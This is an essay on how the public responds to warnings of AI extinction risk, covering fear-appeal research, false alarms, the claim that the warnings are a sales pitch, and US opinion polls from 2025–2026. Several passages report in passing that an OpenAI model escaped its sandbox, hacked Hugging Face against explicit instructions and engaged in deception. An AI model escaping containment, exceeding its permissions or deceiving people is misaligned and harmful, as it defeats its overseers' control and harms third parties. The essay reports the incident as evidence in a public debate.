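The LessWrong post also contrasts a PauseAI protest in London in February 2026, which drew about 300 people, with a petition against one data center in Pennsylvania, which collected over 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing is much easier than marching. PauseAI's turnout has also grown since then. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports around 1,000 people at the group's rally on November 21. That is still tiny for a cause that half of Americans say they believe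 in.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for why extinction moves people so little. People avoid thinking about death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The team acknowledges inferring these from research on other subjects. The first is the shakiest, because Many Labs 4, a large replication project, could not reproduce a classic experiment in which reminders of death made people defend their worldview. The third has some support from research on AI stories. *if trying to communicate about ai risks make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a study in which the most compelling story had a single identifiable victim, killed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed. That story was hypothetical, while the others came from the news. People can apparently engage with a mass-casualty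 risk if they can picture a victim.

### Fear and a plan

Psychologists have studied frightening messages, which they call fear appeals, since the 1950s, mostly to improve public health. In 1965 Howard Leventhal and his colleagues gave Yale students pamphlets urging them to get a tetanus shot. The more frightening version changed attitudes more but did not get more students vaccinated. Vaccination rose when students received a campus map with the health center marked and were asked to plan when to go. About 28 percent of these students got the shot, compared with 3 percent of the others.

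Later research mostly supports the view that a plan helps. A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and her colleagues, covering 248 samples and more than 27,000 people, found that fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behavior by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was about twice as large when the message said what people could do to protect themselves (0.43 against 0.21). The meta-analysis found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired. However, an earlier review by Kim Witte and Mike Allen in 2000 found that strong fear appeals with little advice on what to do provoked the most defensive reactions, such as denying the threat.

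A warning about extinction from AI is close to a fear appeal without a plan. A student can get a tetanus shot alone, but preventing the building of a dangerous AI system takes political action, which works only if many people join in. I expect that, as in the health studies, a warning with a plausible remedy would work better than one without, but I don't expect the effect to be the same size.

The health research also has little to say about collective action.

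Campaigners have begun to pair warnings of catastrophe with policy proposals. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script that moves from present problems to emerging ones, then to catastrophe, and ends with specific government measures, including federal tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies. In the first round, participants supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Focus groups are too small to measure this well, but the result suggests that a campaign can win support for safety rules without first convincing people that AI might kill everyone.

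### Crying wolf

Each warning of AI catastrophe that isn't followed by a disaster may weaken the next, as in Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. The public may then ignore a warning that turns out to be right.

The best evidence on false alarms comes from weather forecasting, and it is mixed. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in a 2009 paper that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. In 1996, officials in the Carolinas ordered coastal evacuations for two hurricanes within two months. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left the second time. In a 2015 laboratory game by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, players decided whether to salt roads against ice. Players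 followed advice less when there were many false alarms, but a small reduction in false alarms made no clear difference. Giving players the probability of frost helped more.

The cry-wolf effect is real in some settings, though weaker than the fable suggests. Tornado warnings name a place and time, so people soon learn whether they were right, but most warnings of extinction from AI give no date, so nothing has yet shown them to be false.

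A few calm years are weak evidence against a cautious warning of catastrophe. Suppose a scientist sees a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years, and a listener thinks it equally likely that the scientist is right and that there is no danger at all. If the risk is spread evenly, the scientist's view implies a 97 percent chance of getting through the first three years safely. After three safe years, Bayes' rule lowers the listener's confidence in the scientist only from 50 percent to 49. If the scientist had instead given a 90 percent chance of catastrophe within those three years, the listener's confidence would fall to 9 percent. People who confidently predict catastrophe by a near date therefore risk much more of their credibility than cautious warners do, and they may also damage the credibility of those cautious warners.

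Few listeners do this arithmetic, and many probably remember only that experts warned of catastrophe in 2023, that none came, and that AI researchers warned of it again in September 2026. No experiment appears to have tested whether repeated warnings about AI lose their effect, and the survey evidence conflicts. The LessWrong post, citing the Seismic Foundation, says that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at the foundation, cite the same 2025 research but describe concern as steady at around 60 percent. The two figures probably come from differently worded questions. Even if concern did fall, the cause could be something other than repeated warnings, such as people getting used to chatbots.

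Describing an actual incident may restore the credibility that earlier warnings lost. In the first round of Engagious's focus groups, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which persuaded liberals fairly well but not conservatives. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), hacked others, including the AI company Hugging Face, and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident beforehand. Participants who might have dismissed catastrophe as conjecture now found it plausible. The second round also involved new sessions and other changes to the script, so the incident may not fully explain the difference.

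## The claim that the warnings are a sales pitch

Warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did little to persuade the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. A listener can dismiss such warnings without holding any opinion about AI, by deciding that the speakers have something to sell. But even if every executive who has warned about AI were making a sales pitch, that would not change the evidence about AI.

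### From criti-hype to *The AI Con*

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who warns that social media companies can steer people's minds through advertising has accepted the companies' own boast to advertisers, and repeating it as a warning makes the product sound better than it may be. Criti-hype doesn't require bad faith. Vinsel's complaint was mainly about academics and journalists, who don't sell the product and may not realize that they are helping to promote it.

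When other people applied the idea to AI, its target changed. A Vice podcast summed it up by saying that people tell you a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna tried to expose talk of existential risk as a scam. Leigh Phillips's summary of the book in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) is that they regard AI as elaborate autocomplete that regularly invents things. Their case therefore combines the "only prediction" claim with the "sales pitch" claim. It holds that AI can't do what the warnings suppose, so the warnings must have another explanation, most obviously money. But looking for a hidden motive only makes sense if AI can't do those things, because a real danger would be enough to explain why people warn about it.

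The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of big technology companies, argued in 2025 that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI) keeps money flowing into chips and data centers. It said this promise, which is always described as close to being fulfilled, also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about present systems. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. According to the institute, warnings of extinction often have the same effect, because they too present flawed systems as all-powerful, and they feed the idea of an arms race with China.

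Besides its argument about motive, the institute cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Such evidence bears on AI itself and can go out of date. The survey appeared in March 2025, eighteen months before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3.

### September 2026

Insiders had already warned the public when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in the second week of September 2026. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies, had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Coxon, who had joined Anthropic after more than two years at OpenAI, wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives" and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone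 by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt," because he expected people to dismiss his warning as one.

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with the researcher who quit. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

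Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024, had drawn 6.1 million. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference partly to timing, since the public had turned against data centers earlier that year. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the 110 million views are not evidence of whether Coxon was right. The reply that the warnings are all marketing also spreads through repetition, so its popularity is not evidence of whether it is true.

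On September 12, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman also called for a slowdown. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed slower development (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Other forces were still pushing to speed it up (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*), and President Trump called the danger a hoax.

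### What the critics dispute

In the following weeks, columnists on the left and right told readers not to panic, but their complaints were not all the same, and several did not rely on the "sales pitch" claim.

Some deny that the risk is serious. In *Is AI doomsday another bust?*, Marc Hyden of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares the warnings to the prophecy that the world would end with the Mayan calendar in 2012. He leaves readers to decide whether Trump or the AI industry is telling the truth, then recommends that the companies regulate themselves, which would require a good deal of trust in them. Lind (2026), in UnHerd's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, argues that existing laws with some modifications are enough, because AI is a set of tools with different uses and not a single thing to regulate. Two well-known skeptics, the computer scientist Jerry Kaplan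 (interviewed in Lehmann, 2026, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*) and the psychologist Steven Pinker (interviewed on Shermer's podcast, 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*), argued that the case for doom is weak.

Richard Seymour also denies the risk, although his essay has the "sales pitch" claim in its title. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), he argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no internal goals. Researchers may say that a model "wants" something because this helps predict its output, but he thinks the warnings mistake that description for a real cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation. This argument is about AI itself, and its merit doesn't depend on whether anyone profits from the warnings. But it doesn't rule out the risk, because a system can act without desires, as a thermostat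 does when it turns on the boiler. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents left their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face against explicit instructions, whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense.

Other critics put present harms first. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic blames exaggerated claims about AI for its use in war and health care before it is ready. Gary Marcus, the best-known critic in this group, wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) after Coxon's appearance on television. He rejects extinction by 2030 and says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how a superintelligent machine with a motive would manage to kill every last person. But he told Fox Business in October that AI will cost lives and that self-regulation is not enough (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless'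 technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).

A third complaint is about who holds the power, and it is compatible with taking the warnings seriously. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, in Current Affairs, asks why private companies should shape the human future, whether or not extinction is likely. Cal Newport, the computer scientist who doubted AI's progress after GPT-5, took Anthropic's staff at their word and was appalled. He wrote that they were claiming to build what they believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, with no interest in stopping.

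### The argument, step by step

Laid out in full, the "sales pitch" argument runs roughly like this:

1. The people who warn that AI could kill everyone work for companies that sell AI.
2. The warning makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investors and customers.
3. So the companies would give the warning whether or not it was true.
4. So the warning is no evidence that AI is dangerous.
5. So AI is not that dangerous.

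Not everyone who warns about AI risk sells AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described a runaway "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year before OpenAI was founded. The AI researcher David Krueger made this point to a Canadian parliamentary committee (proceedings on openparliament.ca), calling the idea that the warnings are a corporate stunt "demonstrably false", though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. Swoboda and colleagues note that many academics and politicians who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI don't share the executives' possible self-interest.

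Insiders and outsiders overlap more than that suggests, however. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the campaigning Future of Life Institute, also led Anthropic's first large funding round. Companies have also benefited from the fear from the start. Seymour cites Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, in which Musk and other early backers of OpenAI constantly played up the threat of extinction.

Whether warnings bring in money is harder to establish than critics assume. *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, published in The New Republic before Coxon resigned, set the companies' warnings beside their record fundraising. Marcus says that venture capitalists put in billions more each time someone screams that AI will kill us all. Both show only that the warnings and the investment coincide. Serazio (2026), in the Fortune commentary *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*,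 at least supplies a mechanism by arguing that if AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle your email. That argument may well work on investors, but it is a strange way to win over the public. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026. Much of the anger was over electricity bills, but it's hard to see how warning residents that AI might end the world would calm them.

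The companies' conduct gives mixed evidence on whether they would warn about AI without a commercial motive. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later, *Time* reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act, and in 2024 the company opposed California's bill on catastrophic risks. This opposition counts against the theory that companies warn about AI to get rules that shut out smaller rivals, but it fits the cruder theory that they welcome the alarm while opposing regulation.

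The private opinions of people at AI companies are better evidence of whether the warnings are a sales pitch. If executives were exaggerating their fears to impress investors, they should sound more worried in public than inside the companies. Coxon reported that executives instead tone down their fears for the press. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This evidence is not decisive, because senior employees also tend to own more stock and both accounts come from insiders describing their colleagues.

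By September, though, the more careful critics had stopped accusing the warners of lying. Marcus accepts that at least some of the companies believe what they say. Seymour, who had called AI risk a "PR game" on X, wrote in Jacobin a few days later that he did not doubt Coxon's or Hubinger's good faith. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not", and says they can be both alarmist and advertising. This view is close to Vinsel's original idea. Critics who hold it no longer infer that AI is not dangerous, since they accept that the risks may be real.

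A few people still attacked Coxon's motives. A commentator at The Daily Wire suggested that he had joined Anthropic intending to quit. Marcus, who disagrees with Coxon about extinction risk, defended him against false claims about his career and against a thread that portrayed him as a Democratic operative.

### Who counts as an expert

The critics' best reply comes from the science writer Philip Ball in Prospect, and it doesn't accuse anyone of lying or depend on the stock price. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he writes that the public assumes the people who build AI must know best, and that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. He thinks the industry has been setting the terms of the debate for years, helped by old stories about intelligent machines and the myth of the lone genius. He quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being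 constructed in this news cycle".

The reply has force because a forecast of extinction combines several forecasts. Someone who trains models may know whether anyone can control them reliably, but need not have any expertise in epidemics, armies or how a society recovers from a disaster. The step from "out of control" to "everyone dead" depends on all of those. On this view, Hubinger's figure of 10 percent deserves much less weight than his admission that Anthropic has no plan, because the admission is within his field and embarrasses his employer.

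Ball's argument is also a problem for anyone who says we should ignore the speakers and look at the evidence, as defenders of I. J. Good and Bostrom might. AI companies own the most powerful models, run many of the tests and decide what to publish, so outsiders cannot simply examine the evidence themselves. That is a good reason to want independent access to the models, which would also settle some of the argument. But it does not justify concluding that the danger is small, because the companies could hide bad news as easily as invent it.

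### How far to discount a warning

Bayes' rule shows how much the speaker's motive should matter. A warning is evidence of danger only to the extent that the speaker would be more likely to give it if the danger were real than if it were not. The table uses invented numbers for a listener who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI poses a grave danger and then hears a warning.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Listener's belief afterwards |
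|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist with no stake | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Company that sometimes exaggerates | 0.9 | 0.45 | 18% |
| Company that would warn regardless | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Company that warns more when there is no danger | 0.45 | 0.9 | 5% |

If the "sales pitch" claim is entirely right, it cancels the warning, and the listener should return to the 10 percent she started with. Her belief should fall below 10 percent only if companies are *more* likely to warn when AI is safe, and hardly anyone argues that. Suppose she then learns of the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and thinks such an incident is three times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. Her belief should rise to 25 percent, even though she gives the companies' word no weight.

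People do not always keep discounting a message from a source they distrust. In 1951, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles on questions such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine. Some students were led to believe that the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had written the article, and others that it came from the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across several topics, trusted sources shifted a net 23 percent of opinions toward the article's position, and distrusted ones about 7 percent, though students learned the facts equally well from both. Four weeks later the gap had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the argument but no longer connected it with its source. Later research found this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions, including that people learn about the source after the message. People usually hear the "sales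 pitch" claim after they hear the warnings, so its effect might fade.

A 1978 paper by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken distinguished two reasons for distrust. Listeners may suspect that a speaker is not saying what he believes (reporting bias), or that his position has distorted what he believes (knowledge bias). The debate over Coxon moved from one suspicion to the other in about a week. People also find speakers more credible when they argue against their own interest. In a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster and her colleagues, a convicted criminal was unpersuasive when he said prosecutors had too much power and persuasive when he said they had too little. An AI company that asks for a slowdown is in a similar position if listeners believe the slowdown would hurt it.

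A study of doctors gives reason to worry that calling AI warnings a sales pitch could lead people to dismiss good evidence. In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues had 269 American doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe a drug were about half as high when a drug company had paid for the trial as when the National Institutes of Health had. The doctors discounted even the most rigorous company-funded trials. Some suspicion is sensible, since a company can choose which trials to publish. But if trained doctors discount a well-run trial because of who paid for it, a voter who has heard that AI warnings are marketing may well dismiss a well-documented incident too.

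No well-known experiment isolates the effect of the "sales pitch" claim. Neither the scientist nor the journalist in Brodeur and colleagues' experiment was selling AI, and Engagious changed other parts of its script when it dropped the executives' warnings. A direct test would give everyone the same warning, vary whether it came from an AI executive or a university scientist, and tell a random half how the speaker stood to profit. It would then show everyone an incident that an outside body had confirmed, to see whether any distrust carried over to it.

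A study of the claim's effects would have to ask about policy separately from worry, because distrust of the AI companies can lead to opposite policy views. Marcus and Hyden both think the talk of doom is overblown, but Marcus wants much tighter regulation and Hyden wants the companies to regulate themselves. Nobody has yet measured which of these views ordinary listeners move toward after hearing that the warnings are a sales pitch.

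## What opinion polls show

Unlike framing experiments, opinion polls measure views that people have formed over years of hearing about AI from columnists, executives, films and relatives. Polls can therefore describe current public opinion, but they can't separate the effect of one message from the effects of the others.

### The polls of autumn 2026

Several organizations polled Americans in the weeks after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and the big AI companies called for slower development. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on September 13–15. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 percent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The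 Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (September 18, 2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it.

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30. In that poll, 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 25 percent were not. When asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm, so many of the 73 percent may be thinking of misuse by terrorists or hostile governments.

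The same poll found that 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet only 26 percent of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing, and about half thought the leaders meant what they said. Evidently many people distrust these executives and still believe them when they say their products are dangerous.

Support for rules was broader than fear of extinction. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) gives results from a poll that the Associated Press and the research organization NORC published in early October. In it, 27 percent thought AI was developing at about the right speed and 8 percent too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important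 for the government to keep AI under human control.

### Before and after the warnings

Pollsters have asked few of these questions more than once, but Quinnipiac has repeated one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, describes a phone survey of 1,397 adults on March 19–23. The pollsters asked whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, as they had in April 2025 and did again in September.

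| | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The large change in opinion came before the warnings. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if September's was similar, the margin on the difference between them is about 4.7 points. The true change could then be anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 3, which rules out a large jump in pessimism but not a small one. The question is also about daily life, so someone could have become much more afraid of a catastrophe in September and still have found AI useful day to day.

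Opinion about the speed of AI looks just as steady, although the comparison is rougher because the pollsters differ. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent held that view in February, and the Associated Press and NORC found 64 percent in the autumn. Between those polls, YouGov (2026) found 71 percent on May 9–11. But 16 percent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while almost everyone in the autumn poll picked a speed. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" was 75 percent in February and about 65 percent in the autumn. Either the public became calmer or most of the unsure people in February had no objection to the pace, and the two polls can't show which.

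The polling firm YouGov has the best series of polls on concern about AI causing human extinction. In April 2023, it asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) reports the answers of 1,989 adults in November 2023, MarketingProfs reports the result for late 2024, and YouGov (2025) gives two results from 2025.

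| | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in the period that began with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and recovered two years later. By September 2026 it had continued to rise only among some people. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives who were concerned went from 45 percent to 44.

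YouGov's other polls suggest that worry grew around the time of the warnings. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports on a survey of September 18–21, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* dates from the week of the warnings.

Even a clear rise in September would not show that the warnings caused it. President Trump called the danger a hoax that month, newspapers were printing new details of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and candidates in the midterm elections were arguing about data centers. Worry was already growing. The share of people answering "more harm" in Quinnipiac's polls rose by 11 points in the 11 months to March 2026, or about a point a month, so a rise of one or two points from August to October could be a continuation of that trend. YouGov's extinction figure rose by six points between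 March and June 2025 without any event on the scale of those in September 2026.

Steady poll results are just as hard to interpret. If Coxon's warning alarmed some people and the replies calling it all marketing reassured an equal number, the total would not change even though both messages had an effect.

Researchers have better methods than comparing two polls. They can question the same people again, which shows who changed their minds and avoids chance differences between samples. Or, if a survey is under way when the news breaks, they can compare people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. This second method is closer to an experiment, though people who answer surveys promptly may differ from people who need reminding.

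### One fear, many percentages

Question wording affects poll results more than anything that happened in September did. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. In June 2025, 43 percent told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Two months later, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list. Nuclear war came first with 55 percent and climate change second with 34. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth, behind pandemics and asteroids.

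| What respondents said | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 63% |
| At least somewhat likely that AI will destroy humanity | YouGov, October 2025 | 53% |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov, June 2025 | 43% |
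| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | The Argument, June 2026 | 27% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16% |
| AI is among my two top issues | The Argument, June 2026 | 6% |

These polls span more than a year and include different groups of people, but opinion did not move by 67 points in that time. The questions measure different things. People can reasonably be "concerned" about a one-in-twenty chance of extinction without thinking extinction likely, and "could potentially threaten" covers many more futures than "will cause the end". The polls that list several dangers measure worry about AI relative to the others, and a person who is quite worried about AI may be more worried about three other things.

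The last row measures priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI extinction likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not rank AI as a top issue. So roughly one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely did rank it as a top issue, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Thinking extinction likely apparently has almost no effect on whether voters rank AI as a top issue.

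Jain argues that the danger of AI stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly. He compares it to abortion, where polls gave little sign of the backlash that followed when the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing jobs to self-driving trucks. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Someone in that position can worry about extinction and still see no point in voting on it.

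People worry more about a danger when it is named. When YouGov asked whether people were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, 41 percent said yes, slightly fewer than had said so about AI in June 2025. The figure for "a technology" should have been at least as high, because anyone who thinks AI might end the human race must also think that a technology might, and the broader question also covers dangers such as nuclear weapons. The surveys took place at different times, but the pattern fits a 1994 finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler that people judge an event more probable when its description spells out a specific way it could happen.

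Poll results also depend on the answer options. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and in March 55 percent chose harm. Gallup (2026) also let people say that AI does equal amounts of both, and 52 percent chose that, while 39 percent chose harm and fewer than 10 percent chose good. A reporter could cite the first poll to say that most Americans think AI is harmful, or the second to say that most have a balanced view of it.

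Support for a policy also depends on the options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48 percent said that AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to continue. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Another 47 percent chose to slow down. Many of the people who back a pause probably want slower development but were offered only a choice between pausing and continuing.

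Poll results also depend on whose risk the question is about. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6 percent saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, but 34.7 percent saw it as that risky for the average American. In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 70 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, but only 30 percent of employed respondents were concerned about their own.

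Open-ended questions avoid suggesting an answer. YouGov had an AI interviewer talk with Americans about AI, then grouped the topics they raised. One of the main topics, and the most emotionally charged, was preventing AI from enabling self-harm, violence, crime and other security threats. These people raised misuse without being asked to choose between misuse and rogue AI, which makes the 52-to-33 split in Quinnipiac's poll more believable.

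### What people think AI can do

Most polls measure worry about AI but not beliefs about its capabilities. One of the best exceptions is a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 adult citizens, conducted from March 31 to April 2. Respondents compared AI with people who do a task professionally, both now and in ten years. The table shows the share who rated AI somewhat or much better than the professionals.

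| Task | Now | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Performing surgery | 14% | 21% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |
| Average of all 22 tasks in the survey | 19% | 23% |

The columns are very similar. Americans expect ten years of progress to change very little, and almost nothing in software and scientific research. GPT-6 Astra's large gain on ARC-AGI-3 came within six months of this survey.

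Some of this may reflect views about people more than about AI. A respondent who thinks only a human can properly judge a court case will give the same answer for any year. This explanation is less convincing for translation or software.

Experts and the public differ mainly in what they expect of AI in the future. For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic surveyed its own staff and American adults in August. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, but 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, against 39 percent of the public. Anthropic's staff are not neutral, but a broader panel of AI experts also expected faster progress than the public did. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports forecasts the Forecasting Research Institute collected from both groups. On questions about capability, experts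 and the public agreed only 9 percent of the time, and where they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71 percent of cases. The experts' median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18 percent of American work hours by 2030, and the public's was 10 percent.

Yet the public expects more job losses than AI experts do. In 2024 surveys that the AI Index also covers, 64 percent of American adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over twenty years, compared with 39 percent of AI experts. If low expectations of AI made people less worried, the public would be less worried than the experts. Instead, the experts, who expect more from AI, worry less, which matches the pattern in the German study.

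Many people also misunderstand how chatbots work. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what a system like ChatGPT does when someone asks it a question. About 45 percent thought it looks up an exact answer in a database, and about 21 percent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. Fewer than a third chose the right answer, that it predicts the next word from patterns it has learned.

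This complicates the "only prediction" claim, because people who make it assume that listeners start out overestimating AI. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a search engine could be more impressed to learn that it composes each answer from scratch. She might also trust its facts less, since nothing guarantees that a composed answer matches a stored one. Both reactions would fit what Chen and colleagues found with their machine video.

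### Do doubters worry less?

No published poll seems to compare the worries of people who think AI is overhyped with those of everyone else, but a few results come close. In the YouGov survey of October 2025, 53 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity. Android Central (2025) reports that 61 percent in the same survey thought it likely that AI "will continue to improve, but it will never surpass human intelligence". These shares add up to 114 percent, so at least 14 percent of adults must have given both answers, and the real overlap is probably larger.

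These people's views may be consistent. An AI less intelligent than its users could still help one of them make a pathogen, and someone can call two incompatible futures "somewhat likely" without expecting both. But the usual argument leaves this group out. They already think AI will never match a human mind, so trying to persuade them of it would not calm them.

Few people believed that AI progress had stalled. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51 percent said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and 8 percent said it was not developing as fast. A larger share, 38 percent in YouGov's spring survey, described themselves as skeptics, but the word could mean doubting that AI works or doubting that it is a good thing. Pollsters would have to ask about each separately to tell which people meant.

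Knowledge is another possible substitute, and people who say they know a great deal about AI are more concerned about it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50 percent of such people were very concerned, compared with 31 percent of those who said they knew hardly anything. In YouGov's survey of late 2024, 49 percent of people who said they knew a great deal were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent overall. But both polls relied on people's own estimates of what they know. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), which draws on 5,154 adults, concludes that using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

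Using AI and claiming to know about it are also associated with opposite attitudes toward it. In June 2025, 51 percent of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, about twice the share among all Americans. People who like AI are presumably more likely to use it, so this doesn't show that using it reassures them.

### Other countries

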